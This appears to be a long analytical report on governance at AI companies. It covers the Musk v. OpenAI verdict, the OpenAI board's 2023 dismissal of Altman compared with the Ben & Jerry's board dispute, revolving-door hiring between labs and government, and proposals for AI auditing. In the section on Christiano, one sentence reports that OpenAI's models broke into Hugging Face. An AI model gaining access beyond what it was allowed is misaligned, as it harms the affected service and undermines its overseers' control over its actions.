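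The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He had three years to bring his claims but did not sue until 2024. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely", Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported.

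According to The Decoder, the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Altman's recusals were adequate, whether he had used OpenAI to benefit Helion, or whether Brockman's ties had affected his judgement. OpenAI won the case, but no court approved any of these arrangements. Musk still insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", but the court made no such finding.

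A decision on the merits might also have left much of this unsettled. Musk's main complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and his lawyers used the outside investments to support that claim. A jury could have ruled for or against him without judging the price of any contract. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court would have to overturn the ruling on the time limit before the case could reach the merits.

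## Two boards that overrode investors: OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's

The jury in Musk's lawsuit also heard from directors who had dismissed Altman in November 2023. Two years earlier, the board of Ben & Jerry's had defied the company's owner, Unilever, by deciding not to renew the Israeli licence. In both cases, investors could not remove the directors, most of whom had no money in the company they oversaw.

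### Who sat on OpenAI's board

| Director | Post in November 2023 | Stake or tie | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No direct equity; outside investments | Dismissed |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | OpenAI equity | Not told beforehand |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | About $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares | Voted for |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's chatbot service, Poe | Voted for |
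| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Formerly at Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to Anthropic | Voted for |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Advised an AI governance centre, as Toner did | Voted for |

Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI let only a minority of its directors hold a financial interest, and that independent directors could hold none. On a board of six, that allowed two directors with an interest, and Brockman and Sutskever filled both places. The figure for Sutskever's shares comes from court papers unsealed before the trial, according to TechYes (2026). The dismissal needed his vote, so it depended on a director with a financial interest.

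D'Angelo had the clearest business conflict. Poe gave users access to OpenAI's models and also competed with ChatGPT. In an essay the day after the dismissal, Loeber argued that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe. Eleven days before the vote, OpenAI had announced a tool for building custom chatbots, a feature Poe also offered. That gave D'Angelo a possible motive, but there is no public evidence that he acted on it. Poe also needed OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's collapse would have hurt him too.

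Toner's interests were less financial. She joined the board in September 2021, shortly before Holden Karnofsky left it because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky founded and which had given OpenAI $30 million. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman clashed with her over it, and Sutskever later testified that he had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. She therefore had an interest in keeping her seat when she voted against Altman.

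Loeber also objected that Toner and McCauley's votes were predictable because both advised the same governance centre. But a board with a mission will naturally recruit people who share views about it, and shared views are different from a shared financial interest.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned from the company. In a public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

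Murati soon tried to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The four directors told staff that the dismissal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said other OpenAI employees would be welcome.

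On Monday about nine in ten employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever signed too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, though he did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

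### What the directors knew

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, Bloomberg reported. In an October 2025 deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had sent to the three independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and he admitted he had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned.

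In recorded testimony, McCauley gave three kinds of reasons for firing Sam Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner had earlier given the example that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

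Murati's testimony bears most directly on safety. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). She also said he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her role is hard to interpret because she supplied evidence against Altman, took his job and then campaigned for his return.

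Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given little justification for it (Quartz, 2026).

These accounts make the case an imperfect test of whether a board will put mission before profit, because a board at any company has a reason to dismiss a chief executive it believes is misleading it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board cannot accept unreliable information from its chief executive. Few governance experts would dispute that principle, though Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000 and his opinion assumed that its version of the facts was true.

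### The law firm's review

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

According to that summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had moved quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company.

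The summary fits most of the testimony about honesty. It fits less easily with Murati's account of the skipped safety review, though directors could have treated that mainly as another reason to distrust Altman. Neither the public nor the departed directors had a published report to check the summary against. The people overseeing the review had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so concluding that he had to go would have embarrassed them. Even so, the published version of the review did not clear Altman of misleading the board or find that the directors had exceeded their powers.

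### Why the board gave way

One explanation is that directors without shares had little sense of how much damage a collapse would do. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, a director, whom Sutskever identified in his deposition as Toner, replied that this could be consistent with the mission. The review's finding that the board did not foresee the turmoil also supports this explanation.

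But Sutskever had $4 billion at risk and did not foresee it either. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. He attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience, which owning shares would not have fixed. He changed his mind within three days, as one would expect of someone with a large stake, though he also thought that destroying OpenAI at that point would harm its mission. The lack of a stake may help explain why directors without shares took the risk, but not why they backed down, since they had no money to save by doing so.

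Many employees had a financial reason to act together. Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Someone with $2 million of shares could have lost the chance to sell them. Thrive also led the investors' campaign for Altman's return.

Signatures alone cannot show how many people signed for that reason. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety (Sarkari Forms). Others may have admired Altman or followed their colleagues. The first people to sign such a letter risk their jobs, but that risk almost disappears once hundreds have signed, and refusing may then be harder than signing.

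Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible. On Friday it publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. The staff letter came only after Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find new employers, and a laboratory with enough computing power for them, within days. The timing suggests that the offer explains why the reversal came so quickly, though it would have mattered much less if the staff had wanted to stay.

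The board's silence made it easier for them to side with Altman. It had a 52-page memo but published only one vague accusation. Nadella testified that he never received a clear reason, according to The Slop News, a minor news site. Meanwhile, McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". The directors may have kept quiet to protect Murati as a source. If so, this hurt them badly, because they also needed her support as interim chief executive. Toner later remarked that Murati had been watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind (凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026)).

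The directors also faced pressure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them that their duty could not be to let the company die. Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

Microsoft's offer and the board's failure to explain the firing fully best account for the reversal, though the share sale also gave employees a strong motive. A fuller explanation might have kept Murati and some of the staff on the board's side. It might also have failed, because employees who were about to sell shares may not have wanted to hear the case against their chief executive.

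The directors' aims suffered in the aftermath. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024 and founded competing companies, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, notes that neither founder adopted a guardian structure. OpenAI also dissolved two teams that worked on long-term safety. D'Angelo, who had helped to dismiss Altman, was still on the board, and Kolter, who joined later, chairs the safety committee, so Fried's remark to Gioino that all the directors who cared about safety had gone was too sweeping. The departures had several possible causes, since Murati herself had worked for Altman's return.

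### The agreement that created Ben & Jerry's board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the ice-cream company to support progressive causes. Its share price roughly halved between 1993 and 1999. Cohen and other investors offered $38 a share to take it private, but Unilever won with an offer of $43.60 a share, or about $326 million in total (van den Hoek, 2025, in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*).

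To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power. It became the only shareholder, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. An "Independent Board" had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could request the removal of one of the nine.

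The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. But a licence is also a commercial contract, so the same decision could fall under both the board's authority and the chief executive's. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement contained no guidance on resolving such conflicts and no way to revise the structure as the companies changed.

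### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included areas beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling, partly because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not approved that promise and told NBC so the same day.

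Fried and Reiter argue that the decision went beyond the company's historical mission, which they describe as sustainability, charity and opposition to certain farming methods. Van den Hoek quotes a broader mission statement, which included eliminating injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace. The statement also called the mission nonpartisan, which supports Fried and Reiter's argument. Unilever initially said that it recognised the board's right to make such decisions.

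The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that received money from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee. A watchdog group complained to the Internal Revenue Service about a $104,000 payment. The complaint alone does not establish wrongdoing, and the payment does not explain why the board unanimously objected to the sales. But the payment does show that a director with no shares can still have interests on both sides of a transaction.

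### What it cost Unilever

According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within days. Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and customers, senators and shareholders protested.

Those market figures are too high as estimates of what the board cost. Unilever reported disappointing results in the same week, as rising commodity prices squeezed its margins. In January 2022, its failed bid for part of the drug maker GSK upset investors again. State funds sold nearly $1 billion of holdings, but other investors bought them, and they made up less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion. The chief executive's departure, announced in September 2022, also followed the GSK bid and the arrival of an activist investor.

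The board could still have cost Unilever a lot of money. A 0.25% fall in Unilever's value would have been $375 million, more than it paid for Ben & Jerry's in 2000.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the disputed areas, with rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors, who had wanted to end his licence, sued. In December Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The directors failed to stop the sales but won something for their cause, so "the opposite of their mission" is slightly too strong.

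A dispute over those payments led to another lawsuit in 2024. Unilever separated its ice-cream business in December 2025, and the new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes, so their protection from removal was now also in dispute.

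### How well the comparison holds

| Feature | OpenAI, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Could investors remove the directors? | No | No, or so both sides assumed at the time |
| Directors' stake in the company | Three of the four who acted had none | None, since Unilever owned all the shares |
| The board's formal power | Full control | Mission and brand only |
| The decision | Dismissing the chief executive | Letting a licence expire |
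| Who defeated it | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | The owner, by transferring the business |
| Time to defeat | Five days | Eleven months |
| What investors could lose | Nearly everything | A small part of a large group's value |

The strongest similarity is that both boards chose their own members and acted without the support of people who could block their decisions. Both had legal authority, but OpenAI's board depended on engineers and computing power, and Ben & Jerry's board depended on a chief executive who answered to Unilever.

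The two cases differ in ways that limit what can be inferred from one about the other. OpenAI's directors could replace every manager, so they did not fail for lack of formal power. Ben & Jerry's directors never had that power. Their decision was openly about the mission, whereas OpenAI's was at least partly about whether the chief executive told the truth. Staff equity and a pending share sale mattered at OpenAI but have no clear counterpart at Ben & Jerry's.

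### Mechanism without a failure rate

The two cases show that directors can use a power investors cannot take away and still lose, because other people control what the company needs. They also show that a board without shares will sometimes accept heavy investor losses, as the theory of disinterested directors predicts, but not how often this happens.

To calculate how often the boards fail when they use their influence, we would need to count the times they used it, and most of those are private. In 2008 Unilever's chosen chief executive proposed closing a Ben & Jerry's factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would betray the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan. The board's part is on the public record because the board described it in its 2022 lawsuit over ice cream in Israel. Without that dispute, the successful intervention might have stayed unknown. The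 account is also the board's own, and the board had a reason to present itself as effective.

Defenders of mission-driven boards can fairly argue that news coverage can understate how often these boards succeed. If a board quietly changes nineteen decisions and loses one public battle, someone counting news stories would find one failure and no successes, although the board failed once in twenty attempts. But news stories also miss quiet defeats. If the same board had also privately dropped thirty objections after a call from its largest investor, it would have failed 31 times in 50.

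## Careers that cross between labs, governments and oversight bodies

People change jobs much more often than boards fight their investors in public, and each job change leaves a dated record. But that record rarely shows when the person and the new employer began discussing the job. That date matters more than the start date, because an overseer who expects an offer already has a conflict of interest.

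| Person | Earlier post | New post | Gap | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, August 2026 | None | None announced |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency | OpenAI director, June 2024 | Four months | Temporary US contact bans, now over |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic director, February 2026 | Five years | Lifetime US ban on specific past cases |
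| Paul Christiano | US government adviser | OpenAI Foundation director, September 2026 | Holds both | Recusal in his government work |
| Dan Driscoll | US Secretary of the Army | OpenAI senior counselor, November 2026 | Two months | One-year US contact ban |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, October 2025 | 14 months | Two-year UK conditions, most now over |
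| Matt Clifford | Chair of a UK research agency | Head of Anthropic's international affairs, September 2026 | Overlapped | Terms agreed with a UK department |

### From overseer to employee

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, co-led the state's working group on frontier AI models, whose recommendations informed the safety law SB 53. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that he had joined the Trust. He planned to leave the think tank he ran, the Carnegie Endowment, in July and return to Stanford University. Instead, after about six and a half months as a trustee, he took a job at Anthropic, as the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reported on 6 August.

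Anthropic said that Cuéllar had stepped down from the Trust to join the company and that the Trust would choose a successor. It did not say when the job talks began, whether he stayed out of the Trust's decisions during them, or whether he would receive shares. The trustees elect most of the board, which supervises the executives Cuéllar now works with. Liddell became a director three weeks after Cuéllar became a trustee, so Cuéllar may have helped choose a director who oversees those executives.

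No public evidence suggests that he was lenient with the company. He may have taken the job because he had come to admire it, and he did give up his oversight role when he joined. But Anthropic's rule that trustees can't hold a financial stake does not cover future salaries. A trustee who hopes for a job paying $2 million a year has more to lose by annoying the company than one who owns $100,000 of its stock.

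Some directors have taken executive jobs at the companies they oversaw, as Fidji Simo did at OpenAI. Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, joined Meta's board in April 2025, left it in December and became the company's president and vice chair in January 2026. The stock exchanges' fixed tests of director independence cover past jobs with the company but not future ones, so a director negotiating for a senior post could pass them.

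None of the leading AI companies appears to have published a rule requiring trustees or directors to wait before taking a job at the company. If Anthropic has such a rule, it did not delay Cuéllar. A lighter rule would require a trustee to tell the other trustees as soon as job talks begin and to stop voting. This would place little burden on the company, and publishing the date of the talks would let outsiders see which decisions came afterwards.

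### Officials who join the companies

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board four months after he left the National Security Agency. He knows how foreign spies might steal a model, and he knows the people who buy technology for the intelligence agencies. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI values his security knowledge or his contacts more.

Liddell's five-year gap makes his old contacts less of a worry, though Anthropic (2026) notes that he has also worked on several presidential transition teams. His current posts could matter more. He is a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is developing fusion power, and AI companies need large amounts of electricity. Anthropic did not say whether he would recuse himself if the two companies negotiated.

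Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also drawn members from government and think tanks. Anthropic praised Richard Fontaine's national security experience when it announced his appointment. He has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and still runs a defence think tank. Jason Matheny left the Trust over his own think tank's policy work, and Anthropic has not explained why Fontaine's position is different.

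Driscoll moved much faster. He left the Pentagon in September 2026 after reported clashes with the defense secretary, and OpenAI created a post for him two months later. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Driscoll, as Army secretary, had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. That policy helps companies like OpenAI, but also their competitors, and nothing public links it to his new job. Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that the hire continued OpenAI's practice of recruiting officials to strengthen its business with government.

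Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models before their release. The Daily Beast reported that she left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic the next month as head of beneficial deployments. Her former colleagues still had to evaluate her new employer's models, though her job was not about getting them through safety tests.

### Christiano's two posts

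Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI and one of Anthropic's first trustees. On 16 April 2024 the US commerce secretary named him head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024).

Accounts differ on whether he still had a government job when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he "served" at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but remained a technical adviser at a Commerce Department safety office, which is probably a garbled description of CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that he "is" a senior adviser at CAISI and promised that he would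 recuse himself. He almost certainly kept the post, since a recusal would be pointless if he had left.

Christiano gave up a seat overseeing Anthropic to enter government in 2024, but he stayed in government when he took a seat overseeing OpenAI in 2026. He could probably hold both positions because his government role had shrunk from head of AI safety to adviser. A head of AI safety who could not work on model evaluations would have had little to do, while an adviser can work on other things.

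American law would have required much of his recusal anyway. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of any organisation they serve as a director. An evaluation of a competitor's model could affect OpenAI's business, which may be why he promised to avoid all evaluations, not only those of OpenAI's models.

Christiano's promise covers only his work for the government. If CAISI found a dangerous capability in an OpenAI model and the company disputed the finding, he could not advise CAISI, but he could vote on OpenAI's response as a member of its Safety and Security Committee. He may also have confidential information about competitors' models from his years of testing them. The law forbids him to reveal trade secrets, but he cannot forget them when he judges how far ahead OpenAI is and whether it has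 time to wait.

He also has ties to METR, an outside evaluator that began as part of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded. METR published the first independent findings on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and his committee oversees OpenAI's own investigation. His connection to METR may well make him take unwelcome findings more seriously. Financial News, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that he once shared a home with Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

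Christiano did not mention his government post, his recusal or any pay in his personal statement, but he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could apply that standard by publishing a list of the matters he recuses himself from.

### What American law restricts

No general federal law stops an official from joining an AI company immediately after leaving the government, but Section 207 of the criminal code limits whom former officials may contact on their new employer's behalf.

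- For life, they may not try to influence the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that they worked on substantially.
- For two years, the same applies to specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year.
- For one year, senior officials may not try to influence their old department on any matter. For the most senior, such as cabinet secretaries, the ban lasts two years and covers top officials in other departments too.

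A law of 2017 also bars the highest-ranking generals from lobbying the Defense Department for two years. Nakasone's ban ended in early 2026.

These rules bar Driscoll from asking his old department to buy OpenAI's products until about September 2027. But he may tell OpenAI's sales staff which general to call, what that general worries about and how the budget works, as long as he reveals no secret information. OpenAI said his role has a particular focus on US allies, and section 207 does not generally stop him from approaching their governments for the company.

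Under Section 208, an official who starts negotiating for a job with a company must stop working on matters that affect it. An official who only hopes for an offer does not have to declare anything. Neither section covers Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors in those roles, because they oversee the companies on behalf of private bodies.

### Sunak, Clifford and the British rules

The British government asks former ministers to seek advice before taking a job within two years of leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which could not fine anyone, gave this advice until it closed on 12 October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*, a notice about a former adviser's job. The prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers' cases.

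Sunak's two AI posts were among ACOBA's last cases. As prime minister, he had hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched the institute that tests Anthropic's models. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post concluded that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward. He had met the company once, at a round table, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. The committee was more worried about his influence, and thought that any contact he initiated with the government for Anthropic would unavoidably look like lobbying.

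It therefore barred Sunak, for two years from his last day in office, from lobbying for Anthropic, advising it on government contracts or starting any contact with the government on its behalf. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. It permanently barred him from using privileged information. Anthropic agreed in writing, and Sunak promised his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

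ACOBA records that Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year conditions expired in July 2026, only about nine months into the job. He is still a member of Parliament, and a separate rule bars members from paid lobbying. Free Malaysia Today's *UK’s ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic promised to follow Parliament's conflict rules.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) imposed nearly identical conditions on Rishi Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft, although Microsoft had been much closer to his government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post puts the state's spending with the company at £1.4 billion a year, and Sunak himself had announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain. The conditions look like a template, which makes them predictable for applicants but does not distinguish a company with few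 ties to the government from a major supplier. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) shows that Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had sought advice on an external affairs job at Anthropic a few months earlier.

Matt Clifford tried to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on research, after joining Anthropic in September 2026 to lead its work with governments outside North America. He had also written the British government's AI action plan. An ARIA spokesperson said the responsible department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust mitigations", according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic had said there was no conflict.

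A member of Parliament called Matt Clifford's roles at Aria and Anthropic a "clear conflict of interest", The Stack reported, and Clifford announced his resignation as Aria chair within five days. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, still thought questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a successor. He therefore held both posts for about two months after announcing his resignation over the overlap. Public criticism led him to resign after a formal review had not, but only because he had announced both roles openly.

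### Auditors and evaluators

Once the six companies in the White House accord hire outside auditors, those private firms will face the same temptations as government testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, including any shares in the company. Standard contract terms would prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check, and for a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

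Financial auditing already has stricter rules. An American accountant may not own shares in a listed company she audits. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the accounting firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. The second rule gives the firm a reason to care where its staff go, without stopping anyone from taking a job.

That second rule could backfire in AI. Suppose only four organisations can test a frontier model properly and one is unusually strict. A company could disqualify that organisation for a year by hiring its lead tester. A ban on the individual would avoid this, but it would make testing a less attractive career when the field needs many more testers. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow fast, which long cooling-off periods could hinder.

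The paper shows how small the field is. Brundage, one of its authors, used to work at OpenAI. Others work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models and could gain business from an audit requirement. Dean Ball, another author, had helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Ball is not an auditor, so the proposed cooling-off period would not have applied to him. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, and most of the proposals would restrict people like those who wrote them.

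### The price of a ban

Suppose a government tester earns $180,000 a year and could earn $980,000 at an AI company. If she thinks a harsh report would cut her chance of that job by ten percentage points, writing it costs her $80,000 a year in expected pay. That incentive exists even if nobody has offered her anything. But she might also think that the company wants testers who find real problems, in which case a harsh report would help her.

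A one-year ban on joining any AI company would delay the reward, but it would also affect who applies for government jobs. An engineer who leaves the $980,000 job for two years in government already gives up $1.6 million. If she then had to spend another year in a job paying $180,000, she would give up $2.4 million, or 50% more. The ban would be most likely to deter the people with the best offers.

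Recent events at CAISI show the harm that excluding former lab employees can do. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director, then replaced him while he was still being onboarded. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk cited a *Washington Post* report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

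If the *Post* is right, the government needed to test two leading laboratories' models and turned away Burns, who knew how both laboratories worked, though Fall's resignation doesn't prove that Burns would have done better. But the government accepted other people with ties to AI companies. Christiano, who had ties to the same two companies, stayed on at CAISI as an adviser. Common Dreams reported that Sriram Krishnan joined the White House as an AI adviser from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in several AI companies. A conflict rule would apply to all three, so a decision about Burns alone looks more like politics.

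Recusals and contact bans do less harm than a ban on employment, because experts can still change jobs and are restricted in only some of their work. They are of little use, though, for a tester with ties to most of the industry.

### Counting the moves

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, is the fullest count of these career moves. By 3 August the group, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, had found 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry. Its researchers looked for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority by title and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

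Nine days later, the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. More than half were at other organisations. The group's definition of the industry includes chip makers, consultancies, lobby groups and venture capital firms as well as developers.

The count shows that such moves are common, but not that they are unusually common. The 98 people equal less than 3% of the about 4,000 political posts a president fills, and the tracker also includes some career officials. The group does not compare AI with banking or law, which have long hired former officials. Its researchers ran targeted searches, so they may also have found more people at famous companies than at obscure ones.

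It also covers only one administration. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had hired at least two former Trump officials that year and OpenAI at least three, before Driscoll joined. Those numbers are smaller partly because Biden's appointees all needed new jobs in January 2025, while many of Trump's were still in office.

The Revolving Door Project argues that hiring former officials helps AI companies win contracts and weaken regulation, and it wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts. The jobs it lists give some support to the claim about contracts. Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. But the group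 does not identify any decision that these officials made differently in office because of a job they hoped to get.

One way to test that suspicion would be to list everyone who has evaluated models at CAISI or its British counterpart, record where they went next, and compare their reports on future employers with their reports on other companies. Only the governments concerned could do this, because most of the reports are confidential.

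## What statistical studies of other industries found

In other fields, economists have run the kind of test that only governments could run on AI evaluators. They have compared patent examiners' decisions about firms that later hired them with the examiners' other decisions, and followed lawyers and bank supervisors from public jobs into private ones. Others have studied the boards of thousands of listed companies, though none of those boards had to decide whether to release a dangerous AI model.

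### Why AI companies are too few to study

In a hypothetical group of six AI companies, three have directors who own shares and three have directors who do not. Each year, a company in the first group has a 10% chance of a serious accident, and a company in the second has a 5% chance. Over five years, we would expect 1.5 accidents in the first group and 0.75 in the second. With so few companies, there is a 44% chance that the riskier group would have no more accidents than the safer one. With 1,000 companies in each group and ten years of data, we would expect 1,000 accidents in the first group and 500 in the second, and the difference would be easy to detect.

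AI companies also change their ownership or structure faster than the data can build up. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each changed theirs between October 2025 and November 2026.

Companies choose their own directors, a problem that even a large sample does not solve. The better studies use a change that neither the company nor the director chose, such as a new law, a sudden death or a senator's departure.

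### Independent boards and profits

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied 934 of the largest American firms. They measured each board's independence in early 1991 as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, and compared it with the firm's results from 1985 to 1995. Firms whose boards were more independent did no better than the rest. Unprofitable firms tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

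That pattern could hide a benefit of independent directors. If a firm earning 4% on its assets adds independent directors and recovers to 6%, while its competitors earn 8% throughout, it still looks worse than they do. Following firms for years reduces this problem but does not remove it.

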